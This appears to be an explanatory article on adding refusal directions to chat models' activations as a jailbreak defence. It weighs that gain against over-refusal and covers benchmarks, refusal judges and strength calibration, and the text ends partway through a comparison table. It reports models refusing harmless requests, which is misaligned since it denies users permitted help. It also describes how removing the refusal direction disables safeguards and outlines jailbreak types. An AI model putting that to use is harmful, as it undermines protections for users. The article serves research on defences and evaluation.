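# Adding refusal directions to make language models safer, and the cost in over-refusal

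## What a refusal direction is and how refusal is measured

Companies that release chat models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on building a weapon. People get around this training with jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse. The models also refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, which researchers call over-refusal.

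An operator can make a language model refuse more often without retraining it by adding a fixed list of numbers, called the refusal direction, to the model's internal state while it runs. Changing the internal state without changing the model's weights is called steering. Steering takes little compute and can make the model refuse harmful requests it would otherwise have answered. It can also make the model refuse harmless requests, so whether it is worth using depends on how many more requests of each kind the model refuses.

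### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, then revises that vector in a series of steps called layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of two models in Zhong and Li's *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), each vector has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers. The numbers at any point are called the model's activations.

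A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result back on. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step (the MLP) then works on each token separately. If x is a token's vector at the start of a layer:

x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x at the next layer = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

This running total is the residual stream. Because it is a sum, anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can add a term to it between two layers, and every later layer will process the new term like the rest. Adding this term is called steering.

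A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a widely held hypothesis is that models represent concepts as directions in that space. This would explain why adding one vector can affect something as specific as refusal. How far a point lies along a direction would then show how strongly the concept is present. That distance is the dot product of the vector and the direction, which one calculates by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products.

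### Difference in means

The starting point for most of this work is a 2024 study by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, recorded the residual stream, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Topic, length and phrasing vary from prompt to prompt and largely average out. What remains is whatever separates the two groups.

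The formula needs a layer and a token position. A chat model's template adds a few tokens after the user's instruction to mark where the reply begins. At these positions, the model has processed the whole request but has not yet generated any of its reply. Arditi and colleagues computed r at each of these positions in every layer, which gives 160 candidates for Llama 3 8B, with its five such tokens and 32 layers.

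They chose among the candidates with 32 further prompts of each kind, using the odds that the reply's first token is one that typically opens a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot". A candidate had to pass three filters:

- Adding it to harmless prompts had to make a refusal more likely than not.
- Removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged.
- It had to come from the first 80% of the layers.

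Of the candidate directions that passed, they chose the one whose removal most weakened refusal of harmful prompts. That direction came from layer 12 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B.

This procedure looks for the best vector to remove. When the vector is added, it only has to score above a threshold on a test of whether it makes the model refuse harmless requests. The vector for Llama 3 70B barely passed, with a score of 0.126, compared with 7.681 for the 8B model. Anyone who uses the procedure unchanged to build a defence will therefore get a vector that had to cause over-refusal to be selected.

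### Removing the direction and adding it

Arditi and colleagues tested the result on 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. To remove the direction, they subtracted each activation's component along it, at every layer and every token:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length one. The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests before the direction was removed, and answered many of them afterward. Editing the weights makes the same change permanent. This costs under $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model and, on most tests, barely affects general ability.

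Adding the direction has the opposite effect. They added r at the layer it came from, at all token positions:

x′ = x + r

The models then refused harmless instructions. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous.

Defences add the refusal direction r, usually multiplied by a steering strength α, so that x′ = x + αr. A larger α steers the model more strongly. Values of α do not carry over between models. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues used α = 100 for Gemma 2 9B and α = 2.5 for Llama 3 8B, both with directions of length one. They also found that different kinds of refusal have different directions.

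### Refusal and harmfulness

Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for its effect, but said it might represent something like "harm" or "danger". Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, either of which a monitor can read. A difference in means at the last token of the user's instruction gives the harmfulness direction, which tracks how harmful the model represents the request as being. The same method at the last token of the template gives the refusal direction. In Llama 2 the two have an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The researchers also followed harmless requests with a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Pushing Qwen2 along the harmfulness direction changed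 its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The model can therefore be made to refuse a request that it still represents as harmless. Ordinary over-refusal looks similar. When the models refused harmless prompts without being steered, their activations at the end of the instruction mostly still resembled those for harmless requests.

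### The measures

Some defences steer on every prompt. Others use a gate, a test on the activations that decides whether to switch steering on. A monitor computes a similar score but only flags the prompt and changes nothing. These are the usual measures:

| Measure | Share of | That |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | harmful prompts | the model refuses |
| Over-refusal rate | benign prompts (those it ought to answer) | the model refuses |
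| Attack success rate | attack prompts | yield a harmful answer |
| Defence success rate | attack prompts | yield no harmful answer |
| Recall | harmful prompts | the gate or monitor flags |
| False positive rate | benign prompts | the gate or monitor flags |

A model may still answer a benign prompt that the gate has flagged, so a false positive does not always lead to an over-refusal. Even a low false positive rate can mean many false alarms when harmful prompts are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor with perfect recall and a 1% false positive rate flags about ten benign prompts for every harmful one.

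Refusal rate and defence success rate also differ, because a response can be neither a refusal nor harmful, or it can be both. Arditi and colleagues describe a model with its refusal direction removed that, when asked how to make a bomb, gave something close to a recipe for bath salts. Another such model began with "I cannot" and then outlined how to break into a chemical facility.

An over-refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were used to measure it. Joad and colleagues built a test of 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign, with each half split equally by whether the unsteered model had refused. The unsteered model's over-refusal rate on this test is therefore 50% by construction, whereas its rate on everyday instructions is near zero.

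### The test sets

XSTest and OR-Bench are the main tests of over-refusal. XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), has 250 handwritten safe questions that sound unsafe, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. OR-Bench, by Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), has 80,000 benign prompts that a language model produced by rewriting harmful ones. It also has 600 toxic prompts and a hard subset of about 1,000 benign prompts that several leading models had refused. Cui and colleagues made it partly because XSTest had become too easy, since Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of its safe questions. Among the 32 unsteered models they tested on OR-Bench, those that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to reject more benign ones (rank correlation 0.89).

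Researchers often test whether models refuse harmful requests with HarmBench, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), a list of 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only. JailbreakBench, by Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 benign ones on the same topics and keeps an archive of jailbreak prompts. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the benign requests even with no defence in place, and Chao and colleagues acknowledge that some of those requests are borderline.

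WildGuard (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) is both a dataset of 92,000 labelled examples, covering plain requests and jailbreaks, and a classifier trained on that dataset to detect harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals.

### Who decides what counts as a refusal

The oldest way to measure refusal is to search the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This is fast and reproducible, but it makes obvious mistakes. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-4 how to dispose of a dead hamster, phrase matching counted the reply as a refusal because it began by saying sorry about the hamster. Phrase matching is worse at detecting whether a jailbreak has worked. In Chao and colleagues' comparison, it agreed with human experts on 56% of replies, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B each agreed with them on about 90%. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum reply length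 can shift a phrase-matched attack success rate by up to 30%.

A classifier trained to detect harmful text can measure attack success but not over-refusal, because a refusal of a benign question contains nothing harmful. Measuring over-refusal requires a method that detects refusals. Rao and colleagues tested how well several methods do this on replies to XSTest prompts, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. Llama Guard 2, a harm classifier, scored 64.1, below even phrase matching at 71.0. WildGuard scored 92.8 and GPT-4 scored 98.1.

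The same replies can yield an over-refusal rate anywhere from 36% to about 60%, depending on the judge. Röttger and colleagues scored one set of replies to safe questions, from Llama 2 with its original system prompt, in three ways. Human annotators labelled 38% of the replies as full refusals and another 21.6% as partial refusals, in which the model often declined and then answered anyway. Phrase matching gave a refusal rate of 48.4%. GPT-4 gave 36%, counting full and partial refusals together. A ten-point difference between two papers that used different judges may therefore come from the judges rather than the defences.

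By 2026 language models had become the default judges of refusal, according to the review *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), and the more careful studies used panels of models from several vendors. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) still uses phrase matching to measure over-refusal, partly because it is easier to reproduce. Studies with model judges also set rules for unclear cases. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a vague deflection with no content counts as a refusal, and a request for clarification counts as ambiguous. Model judges can be quite consistent, and two of them in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The main judge also agreed well with native speakers of most of the Indian languages in the study, but agreement was only 0.56 for Telugu.

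Steering a model's activations can also make it write nonsense, which complicates measuring refusal. Zhong and Li therefore sort replies to harmful prompts into refusals, real compliance and degenerate output, which covers incoherent text and partial leaks. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B towards a compliant persona, it refused only 1.6% of harmful prompts, complied with 42% and gave degenerate replies to the other 56%. Its score on StrongREJECT, a standard automated measure of harmful compliance, was just 7%. Treating that score as an attack success rate would imply a defence success rate of 93%, even though the model had almost stopped refusing.

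## Adding the refusal direction to every prompt

The simplest defence adds the refusal direction on every prompt. It doesn't first check whether a prompt is harmful, so attackers have no check to evade. However, it pushes the model towards refusal as much on benign prompts as on jailbreaks, so the model may refuse many benign prompts.

### The operation step by step

The formula is x′ = x + αr, which some papers write as h′ = h + λr, among them Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*. An operator carries it out in four steps:

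1. Compute r from the model's activations on two sets of prompts.
2. Choose the layer or layers at which to add it.
3. While the model reads a prompt, add αr to each token's vector at those layers and pass the result on to the next layer.
4. Do the same for each token of the reply as the model generates it.

The extra computing is trivial: in Llama-3.1-8B it comes to 4,096 additions per token at each steered layer.

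Studies differ at every step, including how they compute r. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, whereas Sheng and colleagues used only harmful prompts. Sheng's team ran each model on 720 harmful prompts, sorted them by whether the model refused or answered, and subtracted the average activation for answered prompts from the average for refused ones. Because both groups contain only harmful prompts, the resulting vector should reflect refusal more than harmfulness.

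Layers near the middle of the model usually work best. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, found that steering at a poorly chosen layer either has no effect or produces nonsense. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, searched four models for the layer where steering changed answers most. For refusal this was layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Always Refuse*, looked for the layer where the activations for safe and unsafe prompts separate most clearly, and chose layer 20 in Llama 3.1 8B. Clear separation may not predict how well steering works. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the two groups of activations were and how well steering produced the behaviour.

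Steering one layer can be enough, but Sheng and colleagues steer several middle layers, each with its own r. The additions accumulate across layers, so a strength that suits one layer may be far too large when applied to ten.

Methods also differ in which tokens they steer. Arditi and colleagues added r at every position, and *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) does the same, including at each newly generated token. Raj starts where the reply begins and doesn't steer the user's prompt. Borah and colleagues steer only the first few tokens of the reply, which may be enough to make a model open with a refusal without steering the rest.

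### Choosing the strength

An operator can't determine the right α from the vector alone. If r is the raw difference between harmful and harmless means, setting α = 1 moves the average harmless prompt to where the average harmful prompt lies at that layer. This geometry doesn't determine how the model reacts, and in Arditi and colleagues' tests, the shift barely worked on Llama 3 70B.

Many papers scale r to length one, which discards even this reference point. The right α then depends on the length of the model's activation vectors, which varies with depth and between model families. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that one fixed strength would be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering models away from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), tried strengths of up to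 5,000 on a Gemma model but up to 500 on a Qwen model, whose activations are smaller.

Expressing the strength relative to the activations removes part of the problem. Raj divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the activations at that layer:

relative strength = |α| ‖r‖ / average ‖x‖

A value of 0.2 means that the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical activation vector. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) tested refusal directions on three model families, and refusals rose most in Llama, moderately in Qwen and least in Gemma.

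The operator therefore has to run a calibration sweep, trying a range of strengths and measuring at each one how many attacks the model refuses, how many benign prompts it refuses and how much general ability it loses. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) predicts the shape of these curves using a simplified language model, then tests the predictions on eleven real models and twelve concepts, such as joy and evil, though not refusal. The share of replies that show the concept mostly follows an S-shaped curve as the strength α grows. When α is small, the model's error in predicting ordinary text increases in proportion to α², so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the added error.

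Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the strength in two stages. The operator first finds the largest strength that doesn't make the model's output degenerate, for example by collapsing onto a few tokens. Below that strength, the operator picks the one that produces the most of the wanted behaviour while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit. Raj's sweep of strengths from −2 to 2 used a limit of this kind, allowing a loss of at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on any of three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning.

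The final test should use different prompts from the sweep, because a strength tuned on the test prompts will look better than it is. In Raj's results, this mattered most for the capability budget. Of the 55 settings that met the 3-point budget during the sweep and changed the model at all, 48 still had the intended effect on new questions, and 44 still met the budget.

### Why benign prompts are caught

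A simple model explains the over-refusal. Suppose that a language model refuses whenever the projection of a prompt's activations onto the refusal direction, x · r̂, is above some threshold t. Adding αr changes the projection to:

x′ · r̂ = x · r̂ + α‖r‖

Steering adds the same term, α‖r‖, to every prompt's score, so the model now refuses when x · r̂ + α‖r‖ is above t. This is equivalent to lowering the threshold on x · r̂ from t to t − α‖r‖. Harmful and benign prompts keep their order, so if a benign prompt scores higher than a jailbreak, no value of α can make the model refuse the jailbreak and still answer the benign prompt.

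Suppose the projections of benign prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, those of jailbreaks follow a bell curve with mean 2 and the same standard deviation, and the threshold is 3.

| Shift (α‖r‖) | Threshold after the shift | Benign prompts refused | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 69% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 98% |

The first 1.5 units of shift give a much better tradeoff than the next 1.5. They stop another 53% of jailbreaks and make the model refuse another 6.5% of benign prompts, while the next 1.5 stop another 29% of jailbreaks and make it refuse another 43% of benign prompts. If one prompt in 100 is a jailbreak, even the first 1.5 units cause about 12 extra refusals of benign prompts for each extra jailbreak they stop.

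Signal detection theory provides a measure that separates a lower threshold from a better ability to tell prompts apart:

d′ = z(refusal rate on harmful prompts) − z(over-refusal rate)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. In the example, d′ is 2 in every row because the shift moves the threshold without changing the distance between the two groups. A defence that made the model better at distinguishing harmful prompts from benign ones would raise d′.

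Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied this measure to system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's message. All 13 models they tested were more willing to refuse when the system prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. The average d′ changed much less. For example, it was 2.25 with one type of prompt and 2.46 with another. Telling a model in words to be careful therefore also seems to work mostly by lowering the threshold for refusing.

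Experiments with steering broadly fit the threshold model. Marshall and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B for a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and for advice on changing careers. Without steering, the model refused only the botnet request. With r added at α = 1, it refused both. They point out that plain addition adds the same amount of r however much refusal is already present, so at some strengths the model refuses harmful prompts and still answers harmless ones. Joad and colleagues likewise found that refusals of harmful and benign prompts rise together as the strength increases, and that the gap depends on the direction and the strength.

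Marshall and colleagues regard this dependence on the prompt as a flaw, because they want α alone to decide whether the model refuses. They instead replace each prompt's own projection with a fixed value. At one setting the model refused both requests, and at the other it answered both, including the one for the botnet. As a defence, this would be worse than adding the direction, because it removes the differences in projection that let a model refuse the jailbreak and answer the benign prompt.

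### Where real models depart from the threshold

In real models, the probability of refusal rises gradually as more of the refusal direction is added, and the same amount affects some prompts more than others. Taimeskhanov and colleagues predict that the strength at which a given word becomes most likely varies from prompt to prompt. One fixed strength therefore can't be ideal for every prompt, and if two prompts start with similar probabilities of refusal, adding the direction may reverse which one is more likely to be refused.

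At very high strengths, the order disappears. Each layer rescales a token's vector to a standard size before processing it, so if the added vector is many times longer than the original, very little of the original is left after the rescaling. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, as α grows without limit, the model's next-word probabilities stop depending on the prompt and depend only on the steering vector. The model then treats every prompt the same way, and its output may be a string of punctuation rather than a refusal.

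The threshold model also leaves out damage to the language model's other abilities. It has only two outcomes, refusing and answering, and it assumes that any answers are as good as before. In practice, adding the refusal direction can make a model answer incorrectly even when it doesn't refuse. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that when models write out their reasoning before replying, that reasoning can disrupt simple steering of refusal.

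### A push strong enough to stop nearly every attack

Sheng and colleagues tested the plain refusal vector at high strength as a comparison for their own method, AlphaSteer, which adjusts the steering to each prompt. They disguised 100 harmful questions with seven kinds of jailbreak. Some hide the request in a code, some append a string of optimised characters, and some wrap the request in a story or role-play.

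They then checked what the steered models could still do, using four tests. The first was the set of safe questions from XSTest. AlpacaEval covers general instructions, with an automatic judge comparing replies, and each unsteered model scores 50% on it. The other two were samples of 100 problems each from GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH500 (competition mathematics). Each cell shows the percentage before and after adding the plain vector:

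| Model | Defence success rate | Safe XSTest questions answered | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K correct | MATH500 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 → 100 | 92.4 → 4.0 | 50 → 10.4 | 81 → 65 | 45 → 37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 → 100 | 97.2 → 71.6 | 50 → 4.5 | 96 → 1 | 67 → 2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7 → 99.4 | 82.0 → 6.0 | 50 → 3.5 | 79 → 0 | 44 → 0 |

The 48% for unsteered Llama is the printed average, although the seven separate scores average 49.4%. Steering stops almost every attack on all three models. Llama stopped none of the requests hidden in a code before steering and all of them afterwards. The only attack that still got through on any model was a set of handwritten jailbreaks, 4% of which worked on Gemma.

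Adding the refusal direction to every prompt made the models unusable for almost everyone. Llama answered only 4% of the safe XSTest questions and refused to give a short summary of the plot of *Breaking Bad*. Gemma solved none of the mathematics problems, and Qwen solved almost none.

Llama's results are close to what the threshold model predicts. XSTest questions resemble harmful requests, so they should lie near the threshold and be the first benign prompts refused, while GSM8K mathematics problems should lie further away. Llama refused nearly all of the XSTest questions but still solved 65% of the GSM8K problems.

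Qwen shows the reverse pattern, which a single threshold cannot easily explain. It still answered 71.6% of the XSTest questions while failing at nearly everything else. Sheng and colleagues' scoring may partly explain this, because their XSTest judge, GPT-4o, counted any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, even if it was inaccurate. A model that gives confused answers can therefore do well on XSTest but fail at mathematics. When asked to explain kickball, the steered Qwen said that it could not help and then rambled about which game the user had meant. Steering therefore probably made Qwen less competent as well as more prone to over-refusal.

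The defence success rates have a similar weakness. The judge could label replies to jailbreaks only as "reject" or "jailbreak", with no label for nonsense. In one example from Sheng and colleagues, Llama received a harmful request written in Base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits. With the plain vector added, it replied in Base64 that decoded to gibberish. Unsteered Llama had also replied with gibberish. The 100% defence success rate may therefore include some gibberish as well as refusals.

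These results come from adding the plain vector at one high strength. Sheng and colleagues also tested other strengths, and found that higher ones improved the defence but tended to make the model less useful. An operator who wanted a usable model would choose a much lower strength.

### Gentler pushes

Borah and colleagues tested a milder version, which they call Refusal Activation Steering, on the same Llama model. They computed the vector from about 3,900 safe and 3,900 unsafe prompts and added it at layer 20 during the first few tokens of the reply. Their paper's formula subtracts the average for unsafe prompts from the average for safe ones, the reverse of Arditi and colleagues' order, so adding the vector with a positive strength would push activations towards those of safe prompts. Since refusals went up, the sign was presumably reversed in the experiment or the write-up.

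Their test set was WildJailbreak, with 2,000 harmful prompts written as jailbreaks and 210 benign prompts in a similar style. They compared steering with a system prompt that asked the model to act responsibly:

| Measure | Unsteered | Cautious system prompt | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 45.1% | 49.9% | 68.6% |
| Benign prompts refused | 5.2% | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| Attack success rate, all prompts | 51.9% | 47.3% | 31.3% |

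The abstract reports that steering "improves refusal rate by ∼ 52%" and cuts attack success by about 40%. Both figures are relative changes. The refusal rate rose from 41.3% to 62.8%, and attack success fell by 21 percentage points. The refusal rate in the abstract also pools harmful and benign prompts, so refusing a benign prompt counts as an improvement. This has little effect on the figure, because benign prompts are less than a tenth of the total.

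Borah and colleagues also state in the abstract that the method avoids ["collateral refusals on benign queries"]. Their results do not quite support this, and they acknowledge in the paper itself that over-refusal rose slightly. It rose from 5.2% to 7.1%, or from 11 to 15 refusals among 210 prompts. With so few prompts, the true rate after steering could plausibly be from about 4% to 11%.

This result is still better than the threshold model predicts. If the bell curves have equal width, the unsteered model's d′ is about 1.5. Lowering the threshold to refuse 68.6% of the harmful prompts would then make the model refuse about 15% of the benign ones, roughly twice as many as the steered model refused. Steering only the start of the reply may have helped, or the benign prompts may be spread out differently from the harmful ones. A larger set of benign prompts would be needed to tell.

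Borah and colleagues also conclude that steering does not reduce the model's usefulness. They scored replies to WildJailbreak for harmfulness, toxicity and coherence, but did not test mathematics, general knowledge or everyday requests. With steering, almost a third of the prompts still drew a harmful reply. These failures typically involved technical subjects such as mixing chemicals, where an answer can have both innocent and harmful uses.

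In Raj's experiments, steering weak enough to preserve general ability did not make the models refuse more. Raj fixed the steering strengths that met the 3-point capability budget and had the four models write full replies to 24 prompts that tested refusal. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 4 for how far it refused. The average was 2.62 without steering and 2.51 with steering towards refusal. Steering away from refusal lowered the average to 2.25.

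The budget did not fully protect the models either. Averaged across the seven behaviours Raj steered, in both directions, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10 percentage points, even though the settings had passed the multiple-choice tests. Each measurement used only 64 problems, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Still, the average loss suggests that a calibration sweep should include tasks in which the model must write out several steps, because multiple-choice tests can miss this damage.

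## Using a different or more precise refusal direction

Adding the standard refusal direction to every prompt makes the model refuse more benign prompts as well as more harmful ones. That direction comes from comparing broad groups of harmful and harmless prompts. Researchers have tried several ways of finding a more precise direction, hoping to stop attacks with less over-refusal.

### Eleven directions with nearly the same tradeoff

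Models should decline some harmless requests, such as one to summarise a document that the user forgot to attach. Joad and colleagues studied 11 kinds of refusal. Six concern safety or policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four concern requests that a model can't properly answer because they are incomplete, have no determinate answer, need abilities the model lacks or treat it as a person. The last comes from XSTest.

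For each kind, they computed a direction as the difference in means between 32 prompts of that kind and 32 benign ones. Repeating this with other prompts of the same kind gave almost the same direction, with average cosine similarities above 0.95. Directions for different kinds were much less similar, typically 0.4 to 0.6. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity was 0.92 between hate speech and help with crimes, but only 0.13 between general safety and incomplete requests.

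The team then added each direction in turn and ran the same 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign. At strength 100, Gemma refused 98–100% of the harmful prompts and 88–100% of the benign ones, whichever direction they added. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B varied more but did no better. In all 33 combinations of model and direction, the model handled between 47.5% and 55% of the prompts correctly, close to the 50% it would get by refusing everything.

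At strengths this high, almost any refusal direction would look the same. The weaker settings for Gemma are more informative. Each cell below shows the percentage of harmful prompts refused, followed by the percentage of benign prompts refused:

| Source of the direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 95 / 25 | 97 / 59 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
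| Unqualified advice | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| XSTest | 96 / 24 | 95 / 65 | 100 / 96 | 100 / 98 |
| Treating the model as a person | 95 / 24 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 97 |
| Incomplete requests | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 |

At strength 10, the 11 directions are hard to tell apart. Gemma refused 89–97% of the harmful prompts and 20–29% of the benign ones, depending on the direction, which puts d′ between about 2.0 and 2.5. With only 100 prompts of each kind, chance alone could produce differences of that size.

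At strength 30, the over-refusal rates range from 38% to 82%, mostly because some directions take effect at lower strengths than others. Gemma refuses nearly every harmful prompt by that point, so pushing further along a direction that took effect early can only add refusals of benign prompts. Geometry explains some of the difference between directions. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, moving 10 units along one also moves the activations 5 units along the other. An operator could therefore get much the same tradeoff from most of these directions by adjusting the strength.

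The absolute rates at strength 10 are less certain. Joad and colleagues built the test so that the unsteered model would refuse half of each group. If Gemma did, a weak push towards refusal cut its over-refusal from 50% to about 23%, which is hard to believe. In their results, Llama refused 44% of harmful prompts and 26% of benign ones at strength 0, so Gemma's real starting point may also have been below 50%.

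Removing the directions has much less uniform effects than adding them. Removing any one of the 11 directions from Gemma's activations eliminated at most 14% of its refusals, while removing a direction built from a mixture of the 11 kinds eliminated 81%. Models therefore seem to have several ways of producing a refusal, so adding any one direction is enough to cause a refusal, but removing one leaves the others in place.

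### The direction changes the reason the model gives

The choice of direction affects the reason given for a refusal. Joad and colleagues had a language model classify 25 steered replies for each direction. All of Gemma's replies cited the model's own limits with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, and all cited safety or ethics with the general safety direction. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% said the request was unclear. For example, when asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along this direction replied that it couldn't understand the question. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen, which often cited safety whatever the direction.

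*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compared refusals because the model doesn't know the answer with refusals because answering would be unsafe. It used 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In one template, the user asks how to find a person's phone number. The model can't know the number if the person is fictional, and it shouldn't help if the person is real and the number is private. Each of these prompts has a near-copy that the model can safely answer.

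The researchers subtracted the activations for the answerable prompts from those for the refused ones to get one direction for each reason for refusal. In six models, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70–0.79 at the layer where they were closest. They then scaled each direction to length one and split it into a part that both directions share and a remainder perpendicular to that part. The shared part had a length of 0.92–0.95 and the remainder 0.32–0.39.

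Adding the remainder from the knowledge direction made refusals sound more uncertain, and adding the remainder from the safety direction made them sound more concerned with harm. The researchers illustrated this with replies to one matched pair of prompts, so it isn't clear how reliable the effect is. They measured how much adding the full directions increased refusals on the answerable prompts, so all of that increase was over-refusal.

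If a defence uses a direction drawn from safety refusals, the model at least gives the user a fitting reason for refusing when the request really is harmful. A direction that makes the model claim to be confused could also distort the measured results, because some judges would count such a reply as ambiguous.

### Vectors for other traits also shift refusal

Steering vectors that operators use to change a model's tone or personality can also affect refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) computed vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness and added them to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. It tested the models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, both as written and inside simple jailbreak templates.

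Depending on the trait, the attack success rate rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50. Qwen 14B gave harmful answers to 4% of the plain requests without steering and to 42% when steered towards self-awareness. When the steered model's requests also used a jailbreak template, the rate reached 80%.

In five of the six models, the cosine similarity between a trait's vector and the refusal direction predicted these effects well. For a jailbreak that dictates the opening words of the reply, it accounted for at least 85% of the variation in how attack success changed. Attacks succeeded more often when the vector pointed away from the refusal direction and less often when it pointed towards it. The smallest model, Qwen 3B, did not show this relationship.

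Steering for these traits also made the models refuse more benign prompts. Subtracting the refusal direction from a trait's vector undid only part of the damage to safety. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) likewise found that removing any single known direction isn't enough, but that the part of a vector that weakens safety can be separated from the part that produces the wanted behaviour. An operator who steers for personality should therefore measure refusals of harmful and benign prompts again afterwards.

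### Subtracting the part that causes false refusals

Subtraction can also improve the refusal vector itself. Sheng and colleagues use "vector calibration" for methods that refine the vector and then add it to every prompt as before. These methods assume that the usual vector combines several directions, some of which cause false refusals.

One of the methods they tested comes from Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, who wanted to reduce over-refusal rather than block attacks. They computed two vectors, each from 128 prompts of each type. The first, v, is the usual refusal direction. The second, w, uses benign prompts that the model refused in place of the harmful ones:

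w = mean(benign but refused) − mean(harmless)

The prompts for w came from the hard subset of OR-Bench. In Llama 2 7B, w captured more than false refusals. Removing it from the activations made the model answer all of the OR-Bench prompts, up from 15%, but also raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 2% to 46%.

Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted from w whatever it had in common with v:

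w′ = w − λ (v̂ · w) v̂

Here v̂ is v scaled to length one. With λ = 1, w′ is at right angles to v. Lower values of λ leave some of the overlap, so removing w′ reduces refusal further. Removing w′ with λ = 1 raised the share of OR-Bench prompts the model answered to 66%, while the share of harmful requests it answered stayed at 3%. The method also helped four other models, though less. Llama 3 8B, for example, went from answering 27% of the OR-Bench prompts to 48%. Accuracy on general tests fell by at most about a point. The harmful requests were plain, so the results provide little evidence about jailbreaks.

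A false-refusal vector calibrated on one test of over-refusal may not remove other kinds of false refusal. Joad and colleagues also computed a false-refusal direction by comparing benign prompts that a model refused with benign prompts that it answered. This direction was almost at right angles to the one for refusals of harmful prompts, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, which supports the idea that the two are separate. But when they recomputed the false-refusal direction from XSTest, it had a similarity of only 0.15 with the first version and 0.53 with the direction for harmful prompts. This comparison is rough because the XSTest version relied on just 23 refused prompts.

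As a defence, Surgical works in reverse. According to Sheng and colleagues, the operator subtracts the components associated with false refusals from the refusal vector and adds what remains to every prompt. They compared it with *Jailbreak Antidote* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which finds its direction with principal component analysis, a way of identifying the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Jailbreak Antidote then leaves most of the numbers in each activation vector unchanged.

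The tests were the same as for the plain vector, and all figures are percentages:

| Model | Method | Defence success rate | Safe XSTest questions answered | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K correct | MATH500 correct |
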